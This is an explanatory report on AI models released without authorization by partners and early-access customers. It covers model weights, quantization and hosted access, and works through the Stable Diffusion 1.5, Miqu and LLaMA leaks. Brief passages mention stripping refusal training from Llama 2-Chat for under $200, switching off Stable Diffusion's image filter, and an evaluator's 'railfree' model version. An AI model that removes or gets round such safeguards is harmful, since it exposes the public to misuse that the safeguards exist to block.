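# Unauthorized AI model releases by partners and early-access customers

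## What counts as an unauthorized release by a partner?

An unauthorized release of an AI model happens when someone publishes the model, or opens access to it, without the consent of a party that claims the right to decide. The person or company responsible may have received the model legitimately. Developers routinely share models with other organizations before releasing them to the public, or without ever doing so, and some recipients have passed them on. The video-software company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023, after the company had shared it with researchers. In 2024, a model by the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer's employee under the name Miqu. In two other cases, outsiders could use a restricted model but nobody obtained its files. These were OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2024 and,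 in 2026, Mythos, which Anthropic restricts because it is so good at finding flaws in software.

### Files and hosted access

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Finding good values for a leading model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing. The weights fit in one file or a small set of files, and anyone who has them can run, alter and copy the model.

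Model weights are easier to take than other AI secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and staff members' memories. Someone who gets the weights has a finished model, whereas someone who learns a rival laboratory's technique still has to train a model with it.

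Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. They often publish one as a numbered version, so an early recipient may get a different checkpoint from the one the public eventually gets. OpenAI said in a questionnaire response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

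A quantized copy of a model stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller file is quicker to share and runs on cheaper machines. It is only slightly less accurate, so a leaked quantized copy still gives people most of the original's capability.

The alternative to handing over a file is hosted access. The model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users send requests to it through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send the requests. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of sharing that runs from models no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and code. For leaks, the most important point on that scale is where users can download the model instead of working through an API. The scale does not include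 a file lent privately to one customer, since the public cannot get it, but that customer has the same technical ability to use the file as anyone who downloads a published one.

According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The holder can quantize the copy, combine it with other models and redistribute the result without the developer's knowledge. They can also cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

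Deleting the public copy only partly helps. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers post code and models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already saved the file can upload it somewhere else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the deliberate publication of weights irreversible because the developer can no longer see or influence the copies, and the same is true of a leaked file.

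Hosted access can be turned off and later restored, as happened in June 2026. The US government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Two weeks after the ban, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Nobody can revoke access this way to a file that is already on other people's disks. Cutting off hosted access only stops further use, and users keep any answers, code or video they have saved.

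### Who receives a model before the public

Some recipients help to make or run the model. Co-developers may need the weights themselves, because they train or adapt them. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the clearest public statement on this, from October 2023. OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models outside the company only to its technology partner Microsoft, and gave other outsiders API access. Cloud hosts serve a model to customers from their own data centers, so the weights are on their machines even if no customer ever sees them. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered an early version of Mythos from its Virginia region to an initial allow-list of organizations, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Contractors get access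 because they do work for the developer, and outsiders used Mythos through one such vendor in 2026.

Other recipients want to use the model. Paying customers may get it early because the developer, or lately the government, prefers to start with a small group. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 partners, with the US government's approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 organizations access to Mythos in April 2026 so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and wanted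 to give defenders a head start.

Invited testers get a model to try it out. In October 2026 Google Cloud opened an invite-only preview of three OpenAI models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that participants could use them for development and internal testing but not in finished services. Research applicants ask for a model to study it, and they are the outsiders most likely to want the weights themselves, since some experiments require changing them. Meta lent out LLaMA this way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes letting only credentialed researchers download future models that are too capable to publish openly.

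The remaining recipients are outside evaluators, who test what the model can do and how it might fail. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its wider release and had access to both the final checkpoint and a version it calls "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards. An evaluator can therefore have access to a more dangerous version of a model than any customer will get. Some evaluators now work on the developer's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six due to spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other organizations in the same pilot.

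Governments test models for similar reasons, and also for national security. Britain's AI Security Institute examines new models for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, but reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

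In nearly all of the recent examples, the recipient uses a model that stays on somebody else's servers. The model file itself goes to cloud hosts and the occasional co-developer. This limits the damage a careless partner can do, but the number of partners is growing, and each brings its own employees and suppliers. The developer doesn't always choose its partners alone. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program that gives companies the most advanced models before the public, and reports confusion about how it works. OpenAI said of its own government-approved list in June that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

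### Neighbouring events

Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* quotes OpenAI on the need to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized release or compromise". That phrase covers several kinds of event that require different defences.

Theft by an outsider has received the most study. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes work that the security company's head wrote with RAND, a research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Defenses meant to keep these attackers out don't help against a partner who already has access. Releases by partners are also better documented publicly. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. By then LLaMA and Miqu had both been on the open internet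 for more than a year, and in each case the developer had chosen to share the file before it leaked.

A leak by the developer's own staff can do the same harm, but the developer employs those people, decides which machines they may use and can monitor its own network. When a partner's employee uploads the file, the developer normally has a contract with the partner company but not with that employee.

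A release caused by the developer's own mistake, such as leaving a private download page open to everyone, does not count as an unauthorized release by a partner. No recipient has broken a promise, and it is the developer's procedures that need fixing. Misuse of a model that is already public does not count either. For example, *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that somebody used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which their licence forbids. If the allegations are true, this use broke the licence but did not release a model.

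An unauthorized release by a partner differs from all of these because the developer deliberately gave somebody a model, or the use of one, and the model then spread further than some party with a claim over it had agreed to. It is a weight leak if the model file gets out, and an access leak if outsiders can use the model but do not obtain the file. Some cases can be hard to distinguish from theft. People who get in through a vendor's account look much like intruders, but the developer had set up that access for a partner, and how careful the partner is determines who else can use it.

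### Three questions for every case

Whether a release is unauthorized depends partly on whether the recipient had a right to publish the model. That right can come from a contract, a licence or joint development of the model, and the documents may be vague or contradict each other. The definition therefore covers a party that *claims* the right to decide. Runway, for example, did not accept that it needed anyone's permission. METR, by contrast, worked with OpenAI under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve even METR's written findings before they were published. The recipient's rights also affect what the developer can do after a release. A takedown request, which is a demand that a hosting site remove material, usually relies on copyright, so a developer is in a weak position to make one if its partner has an equal claim to the work.

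To count, the partner must have held the model file, and announcements that a partner has "access" to a model often leave this unclear. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint through an API, so it had no file to upload. An old checkpoint or a quantized copy counts as the file, even if the developer considers it a lesser version.

Undoing a release here means ending outsiders' ability to use the model. It does not reverse what they did in the meantime. Whether the developer can undo a release depends mostly on who held the file. A hosting site might remove an upload before anybody saves it, but the developer could not be sure that nobody had. With hosted access, the developer can end a leak only after noticing it, and may not be able to shut out the wrong users without shutting out others. When the US directive covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic switched its models off for everybody.

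The table applies these questions to the main cases.

| Case | Who had the model | Right to publish? | Held the file? | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Runway, a co-developer | Disputed | Yes | No |
| LLaMA (2023) | Research applicants | No | Yes | No |
| Miqu (2024) | An early-access customer | No | Yes, a quantized copy | No |
| Sora (2024) | Invited testers | No | No | Yes, by cutting off access |
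| Mythos (2026) | A vendor | No | No | Yes, by cutting off access |

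## Did Runway have the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Runway's release is the only case in the table above where the right to publish is disputed. Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. In October 2022 Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Stability AI, the British start-up that had supplied the computers for training Stable Diffusion, called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove the file, but soon withdrew the request. No court has decided which company was right. The public documents favour Runway, mainly because nobody has produced an agreement that gave Stability a veto, but they do not show who trained version 1.5 or on what terms Runway held the file.

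### Who made Stable Diffusion

The fullest account of the model's origin is in the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability over the use of its pictures in training, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, had to decide who was responsible for the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The research began at CompVis, a university computer-vision group headed by Björn Ommer, first in Heidelberg and later in Munich. Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of Runway and others published a paper on latent diffusion models in December 2021. A diffusion model starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step until it has a picture that fits the description. Existing models did this directly on the pixels. The paper's method compresses the images first and runs the diffusion on the compressed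 version, so it needs less computing and can produce higher-resolution pictures.

CompVis published its code and a set of weights the day after the paper appeared. It released an updated model in April 2022, and Getty and Stability agreed at trial that Stability was not responsible for that model. Stability's technical expert told the court that the paper and the CompVis code provided the underlying architecture of the first Stable Diffusion.

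Stability's main contribution was computing power. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, made an agreement with Rombach, and Stability then gave Rombach and another CompVis researcher access to a cluster of processors it had through Amazon's cloud business. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published on 10 August 2022, the model was trained over the previous month on a cluster of 4,000 A100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI work. Ommer said the extra computing power and extra training examples made the model one of the most powerful of its kind. The examples came from lists of captioned web images compiled by LAION, a German non-profit that Stability also supported with computing power.

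Stability did more than fund the work. In its launch announcement, it credited insights from earlier models by Katherine Crowson, its lead generative AI developer, and mentioned a trial with more than 10,000 users. The High Court also saw chat messages from May and June 2022 in which Mostaque and his staff discussed the training with Rombach, Esser and other researchers. But Stability also said in the announcement that Esser and Rombach led the work.

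On 22 August 2022 the public could download versions 1.1 to 1.4 from CompVis's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face. Stability AI publicized the release, linked to those pages and offered version 1.4 through DreamStudio, its commercial website, where users could make images without downloading anything. Stability's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* promised optimized versions of the model and other variants "in the coming period". Many users took version 1.5 to be the next of these, and by October some were complaining that Stability had been promising it for weeks.

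### Why Stability was waiting

Stability was under political pressure by then. On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the US National Security Advisor and the White House science office, urging them to restrict access to open-source models like Stable Diffusion (Foundation for American Innovation, *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*, 2022). In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she objected that anyone with the open code could easily get around Stable Diffusion's image filter and make propaganda, violent images and pornography that OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, blocked.

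Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, explained the delay in an essay, *Why the Future of Open Source AI Is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5*, published the same week as Runway's release. He wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to stop people using the model for illegal purposes or to hurt others. Stability was forming a committee to decide questions such as how to clean training data and when to release models. Users on Hugging Face replied that version 1.4 was already public and that people had switched off its filter almost immediately. The essay explained why Stability wanted to wait but did not identify any right to make Runway wait too.

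Stability may also have had a commercial motive. It had just announced $101 million in funding. On 17 October TechCrunch quoted Mostaque as saying that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users. A company that runs a model for customers can benefit from keeping the newest version only on its own servers for a while. Nobody at Stability gave this as a reason, though some users suspected it.

### Publication, takedown request and withdrawal

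Hugging Face staff seem to have regarded Runway as a legitimate publisher of Stable Diffusion, at least until Stability complained. The edit history of Runway's model page on Hugging Face, *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022), begins on 20 October, when a Hugging Face employee wrote the page's first description and revised it several times. Hugging Face had also added a related Runway model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, to its own software library, and one user pointed out that the release notes called that model official.

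The complaint became public when julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, opened a discussion titled *Report : Legal issue(s)* on the model's page. The employee wrote that Stability had requested a takedown, "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and did not know what agreements, if any, existed between Stability and Runway. It marked the page as having potentially disputed rights, reserved the option of disabling it, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public, but left the file up in the meantime. Users downloaded the file as they followed the dispute, and one posted a version of a demo that already ran on 1.5.

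Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied in the same thread. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion research "that we created and published", and named Esser and Rombach as the model's developers. He said there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". He also mentioned the Open RAIL-M licence, under which the earlier versions had been released. He did not mention any conversation with Stability about the release or say who had trained version 1.5.

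Stability did not answer in the thread. Its lawyers told Hugging Face that they were withdrawing the request, and Hugging Face removed the warning and closed the discussion. One user reported that Mostaque had confirmed the withdrawal on the chat service Discord. Nobody gave a reason. A commenter suggested that Stability had misunderstood the licensing, or had mistaken the file for a different model, and had then realized how bad the publicity would be. Any of these could explain the withdrawal, so it is only weak evidence that Runway had the right to publish the model. Companies also drop sound claims when pursuing them would cost more than they are worth, and by then many people had the file.

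### The argument from the licence

CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4, permits commercial use and forbids certain harmful uses. Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence. A commenter in julien-c's thread quoted the licence's main clauses to make the most complete public argument in Runway's favour.

The licence dated 22 August 2022 identifies the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". Stability is not named, although it might count as a contributor. Each contributor grants everybody a perpetual, irrevocable and free licence to reproduce and distribute the model and "Derivatives of the Model". The licence's definition of a derivative includes any other model created or initialized by transferring patterns from the original's weights. According to the commenter, version 1.5 was made by further training version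 1.2, so it fits the definition. If so, Runway could publish version 1.5 under the same terms, as it did, and so could anyone else with a copy.

Runway also had a claim that did not depend on the public licence. Esser, one of the two named owners, worked for Runway, and an owner does not need a licence to his own work. In the United States, a co-owner of a copyright can generally publish the work or license it non-exclusively without asking the others, but in England and Germany all the owners generally have to agree. Runway was American, Stability was English and Rombach's university was in Munich, so a lawsuit might have begun with an argument over which country's law applied.

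The licence argument is sound, but the commenter took it too far by concluding that nobody can steal a model built on Stable Diffusion, since everyone already has permission to distribute it. The commenter applied this to NovelAI's image models, after hackers had broken into the company earlier that month. The licence on version 1.2 permits people to distribute derivatives but does not require them to. Someone who trains a derivative may keep it private, and may attach different terms to it provided the restrictions on harmful use carry over. Permission to share version 1.2 is therefore no defence for an intruder who copies a private derivative, or for a partner who publishes one after promising not to.

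The licence therefore disposes of one possible complaint, that publishing 1.5 infringed the copyright in the earlier versions. It does not settle whether the additional training in version 1.5 belonged to Stability, or whether Runway had agreed to hold the file back. (It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all, which matters for what a developer can put in a contract and enforce afterwards.)

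### What Stability could have replied

Stability never published a legal case against Runway. Its best argument would have been that version 1.5 was an unpublished checkpoint and so fell outside the August licence, which covered only the checkpoints released with it. Further training had produced new weights, and whoever owned the rights in those weights, if any such rights existed, had not yet offered them to the public.

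The strength of this argument depends on who did the training. Stability had a good claim to decide what happened to the model if its own employees trained it on its machines, but a much weaker one if Esser and Rombach trained it on machines Stability had lent them while Rombach still worked for the university. Valenzuela thanked Stability for the computing, which suggests that version 1.5 was trained on its cluster, though he could have meant the whole 1.x series. Rombach, one of the model's two lead developers, joined Stability as head of research in the autumn of 2022, but the High Court of Justice did not give a more exact date. He may therefore have changed employers during the training of 1.5, or between its training and its publication.

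The word "donation" also weakens Stability's claim. CompVis had used it before Valenzuela did, thanking Stability for "a generous compute donation" on its GitHub page when it released the earlier versions. In the Getty case, Stability itself argued that its investment in the computing had been speculative and that there was no sign it had received anything but goodwill in return. Stability had good reason to argue this in 2025, when responsibility for the release would have exposed it to Getty's claims, just as it had good reason to claim ownership in 2022, when it wanted to control the next version. Still, it's hard to see how a company that got only goodwill for its computing could also have acquired a veto over the model.

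Stability could also have relied on an unwritten agreement. Some commenters assumed that one existed, and one imagined a quarrel in which Stability insisted that the model was not ready and Runway decided to release it anyway. Some evidence suggests that the partners expected to decide on releases together. In a chat on 26 July 2022, Mostaque told the group that "we" would release the model on both CompVis's and Stability's GitHub pages, and noted that Esser and Rombach wanted to use Apache, a standard software licence with no restrictions on harmful use. The model came out only on the CompVis pages, and under Open RAIL-M, so each side had evidently compromised.

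However, a habit of consulting one another is not a promise to wait for everyone's consent. Runway could also have quoted a remark from the same chat in its defence. When Christoph Schuhmann of LAION asked why they should not release further versions straight away, Mostaque answered that he did not want checkpoints to proliferate before the launch, but "after launch all good". This was a casual message about other checkpoints, and a court would probably not have treated it as permission. But it doesn't sound as if Mostaque believed his company had to approve every later release.

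The Getty trial provides better evidence that no written agreement existed, at least for versions 1.1 to 1.4. Getty wanted to prove that Stability had controlled their release, and the two sides had agreed to disclose documents on that question. A contract giving Stability control would have been strong evidence, but Getty relied instead on emails, chats and web pages. The judge describes only one agreement about the model's development, the one between Mostaque and Rombach over computing, and Runway does not appear as a party to it. A separate agreement about version 1.5 could still exist, since Getty had dropped that version from its case, but Stability would have had good reason to produce it in October 2022.

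Many of the angriest comments on Hugging Face were about the name. Several people argued that Runway should have called its release something like "Runway Diffusion", because users associated Stable Diffusion with Stability and would take this version for an official one. The concern was reasonable, and Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, had raised a similar one two weeks before the August launch. In a chat, he warned the group about using one name for both the academic model and Stability's commercial service. He wrote that if somebody made horrible pictures with the unfiltered download and posted them as the work of "Stable Diffusion", it might be hard to explain the difference. He suggested releasing the academic code under another name, but the group kept the single name.

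That decision weakened any claim by Stability that it alone owned the name. CompVis used the name on its GitHub and Hugging Face pages, and Esser had a GitHub page called "stable-diffusion" as early as June 2022. Mostaque himself had directed Amazon to that page. The Open RAIL-M licence does not allow people to use the licensors' trademarks, but the licensors it lists are Rombach, Esser and contributors. Stability wanted the file taken down, but even a successful complaint about the name would only have forced Runway to rename the model.

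### The Getty judgment

Getty sued Stability in January 2023. By the end of the trial in June 2025, it had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that people who downloaded the model imported it into the country. For versions 1.1 to 1.4, the only downloads were on the CompVis pages. DreamStudio and Stability's API ran the model on servers abroad, so users never received the file. The judge therefore had to decide whether Stability was responsible for what appeared on CompVis's pages.

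Getty cited messages Mostaque had written before the model's launch. In June 2022 he sought support for "our cutting edge open image model", and in July he told a potential backer that "our stable diffusion image model" was nearly ready. Smith reasoned that collaborators talk like this and that the messages did not show that Stability controlled the release. Stability's two August announcements had sent readers to CompVis's pages for the code and the description of the model. The licence named Rombach and Esser. In September 2022 Mostaque had told The Verge, a technology news site, that a research institute was releasing the model.

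The High Court of Justice concluded that Stability had funded, assisted and publicized the development of versions 1.1 to 1.4, and that CompVis had released them. It found that Stability was not directly liable for anything that followed from their release on the CompVis pages. Under English law, paying for, directing or commissioning someone else's work is not enough to create direct liability. Getty might have argued that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis or Runway, but it had expressly given up that claim before trial.

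These findings help Runway only indirectly, because the judge was deciding who had published certain files, and a company can own a model that somebody else publishes. She also heard very little testimony. Mostaque did not give evidence. Stability had planned to call Richard Vencu, a former employee who had managed its training infrastructure and had taken part in some of the chats, but decided against it the day before he was due to appear. The judge accepted that Vencu might have known something relevant about the release, but did not hold his absence against Stability because the documents already favoured Stability on that point.

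The judgment barely covers version 1.5. Smith wrote that a "further, unofficial" version came out in or around October 2022, and that Getty had removed it from its claim. The court did not decide who owned version 1.5 or whether Runway was entitled to publish it. The word "unofficial" fits Stability's account, but it comes from a background summary, and neither side had reason to dispute it. Stability accepted responsibility for releasing the other versions in the case, but version 1.5 was no longer part of it.

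The appeal is unlikely to settle who could publish version 1.5. Smith dismissed Getty's claim about infringing copies but upheld a small part of its trademark claim, because some older versions had reproduced Getty's watermarks. She then let Getty appeal on the copyright point but refused Stability permission on the trademark point, leaving Stability to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty's appeal concerns what "infringing copy" means, in particular whether a model can be one without containing an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. The hearing was due in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

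The case shows that a company with the right to release a model can face legal liability for doing so. If Getty wins its appeal, Stability could be liable for later versions whose files it published itself. Other rights holders have also made claims against both companies. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, is suing Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt in California for allegedly using at least 100,000 of its pictures to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

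### How Stability gained control with version 2.0

Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, five weeks after Runway published version 1.5. This time it put the code and weights on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, under a licence that names Stability as a copyright owner. Rombach, by then a Stability employee, led the work with Crowson. The team trained the model from scratch with a new dataset and a different text encoder, so version 2.0 contained none of the weights that CompVis had released. The argument that version 1.5 was a derivative of an openly licensed model therefore could not have applied to version 2.0.

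| | Versions 1.1 to 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2022 | October 2022 | November 2022 |
| Publisher | CompVis | Runway | Stability |
| Licence | Open RAIL-M, naming Rombach, Esser "and contributors" | Open RAIL-M | Open RAIL++-M, naming Stability as an owner |
| Weights at the start of training | New | Those of version 1.2, according to a commenter | New |
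| Rombach's employer | The university in Munich | The university or Stability | Stability |

In its announcement of version 2.0, Stability again credited Rombach and Esser with leading the original release. Its later accounts vary in emphasis. In material for a US House of Representatives hearing in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) wrote that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion. The following month, Mostaque called the company "a collaborator in the development of the first release". In July, Brooks (2023), who testified to a Senate committee for Stability, said that in 2022 "we took over the exclusive development" of the model.

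These statements are compatible. A company can only take over development that others have been doing, and on its *Stable Safety* page, Stability AI makes promises about the versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which implies there are others. But Brooks did not say when in 2022 the takeover happened. If it was before October, Stability had some basis for treating version 1.5 as its own, but if it came with version 2.0, Runway published the last model from the period of shared development. Neither company seems to have given a more detailed account since.

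Even with version 2.0, Stability controlled only the timing and terms of the first release, because anyone could redistribute the weights once they were public under an open licence. Stability kept more control over a later model, Stable Diffusion 1.6, which it introduced in November 2023 and has offered only as a hosted service, without publishing the weights. Despite its name, that model has the architecture of a newer series.

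Paying for a model's training does not by itself give a company control over its release. Stability provided the computing for both version 1.4 and version 2.0, but it controlled the release of only version 2.0. For that version, it also employed the lead researcher, had its name on the licence and started from weights that belonged to nobody else. To control releases in the 1.x series, Stability would have needed a written agreement with Runway and the university on who owned each checkpoint and who could publish it, preferably before it gave their researchers access to the cluster.

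## How did files lent to customers and researchers get out?

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 under its own name and argued that it was entitled to. The people who leaked Mistral's model Miqu and Meta's LLaMA posted anonymously and had no apparent right to the files. According to Mistral, a customer's employee leaked Miqu. Whoever leaked LLaMA used a download link that Meta had sent to a research applicant. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Weights also got out shortly before the public releases of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, but nobody has established who leaked them.

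### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a set of files named miqu-1-70b, according to VentureBeat. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who run language models on their own computers began testing the model and soon suspected that it came from Mistral.

One clue was that Miqu Dev had written on the page that the model used Mistral's prompt format, the layout a user's message must have when it reaches the model. The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

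The model was also surprisingly good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most of the tests users ran. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Second State quoted a user who ranked it just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and measured about 61% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Miqu's answers also resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted service, and some users concluded that they now had Medium's weights.

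None of this proved that the model came from Mistral, because any developer can adopt Mistral's prompt format and unrelated models often get similar scores. Similar answers are better evidence, but someone outside Mistral could have produced them by training a model on Mistral Medium's output.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post on X, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's published model Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". Its main phase of training finished in late September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, so the customer could have had the file for up to four months before it leaked.

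Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which is hard to reconcile with "a few selected customers". He may have meant that Mistral had made no secret of the model, or that it had not been strict about who got a copy. If he meant the second, more people than those few customers could have leaked the file.

Much of what users said about Miqu remains guesswork. Mensch's statement contradicts some users' theory that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt. The only support for that theory is that Mistral had a habit of releasing models without explanation and had first published Mixtral as a torrent, a way of sharing a large file directly between users' computers. But Mistral was selling access to Mistral Medium at the time, and a free model of nearly the same quality would have competed with it. Mensch did not say how Miqu was related to Mistral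 Medium. An older model trained on much the same data would explain the resemblance.

In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on Miqu's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove its watermark. Another replied that Mistral had sent some partners a quantized copy and that this was the copy that leaked. Mensch's wording fits the second account slightly better, since he described the leaked copy as watermarked, but he did not say who had quantized it.

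Mensch had apparently started that discussion himself. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files, and Mistral left the model up.

At least one other user wanted the model removed, arguing in a second discussion, *Ethical issue(s)*, that leaving it up would be disrespectful to Mistral and would discourage other companies from sharing their work on Hugging Face. The replies were mostly mocking. One person promised to upload the model again if Hugging Face deleted it, and another was already sharing it by torrent. Users had also converted the files back to 16 bits per weight, which makes the model easier to train further but does not recover the precision lost in quantization.

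Mistral did not explain its mild response. A takedown request would have achieved little once people had saved the files, and it might have annoyed the developers who used Mistral's open models. The model was also out of date, and Mensch took the opportunity to say that the company had made good progress since. Mistral could have objected more strongly, since building the model from Llama 2 did not oblige it to publish the result.

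Mistral does not seem to have identified the customer publicly. It is also not known what terms the contract set for copying the model, what kind of watermark the file carried, or whether the employee or the customer was penalized. Mensch knew within about three days that the leaker worked for a customer. He could have learned this from a recipient watermark, which is different in each recipient's copy. But Mistral may have had only a few customers to ask, and one of them may have admitted the leak.

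Mensch did not say why these customers needed a file when Mistral could have kept the model on its own servers. A common reason is that a customer, such as a bank or hospital, does not want to send confidential records to another company's computers, so it asks for a model it can run itself. The developer then has to rely on the customer's staff not to copy the file.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta (2023) said it wanted researchers without much computing power to be able to study large language models and work on problems such as bias and made-up facts. The licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said it would decide case by case whether to give access to researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent those it approved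 a link to download the weights.

The model was public within about a week. On Thursday 2 March, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in a thread about chatbots, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. CyberScoop dates the post to that Friday. Someone then filed a pull request on Meta's GitHub page, proposing to add the torrent to "save bandwidth". The proposal included the address of Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about having to apply.

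The leaker had also accidentally included a working link to Meta's server in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the link in one of the files that had already arrived. He used it to fetch the weights at about 220 megabytes per second, then told everyone else how to do the same, and for a while strangers were downloading the leaked model from Meta's own server.

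Meta closed the link about two hours later. Within 90 minutes, Presser had put a copy of the whole set, about 235 gigabytes, on a storage service run by Cloudflare, an internet company. The service didn't charge for downloads. Most storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so giving a large model to thousands of strangers can cost thousands of dollars. Presser pointed his download script at the new copy, and his announcement spread widely online.

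On his GitHub page for the script, Presser (shawwn) described the link as unique to the leaker. He told The Verge on 6 March that Meta must have a list of the links it had sent out and could look for the one in the torrent. He also thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee. Analytics India Magazine reported instead that the model itself contained an identifier meant to catch leakers. Presser's account is more convincing because he had found and used the link, and a unique link would explain the reported identifier without any mark in the weights.

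Even so, the link shows only whose access the leaker used. A Meta spokesperson told Vice's technology site, Motherboard, that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). The leaker may have lied on the form or got the link from someone whose application was genuine. Meta does not seem to have named anyone or announced a penalty.

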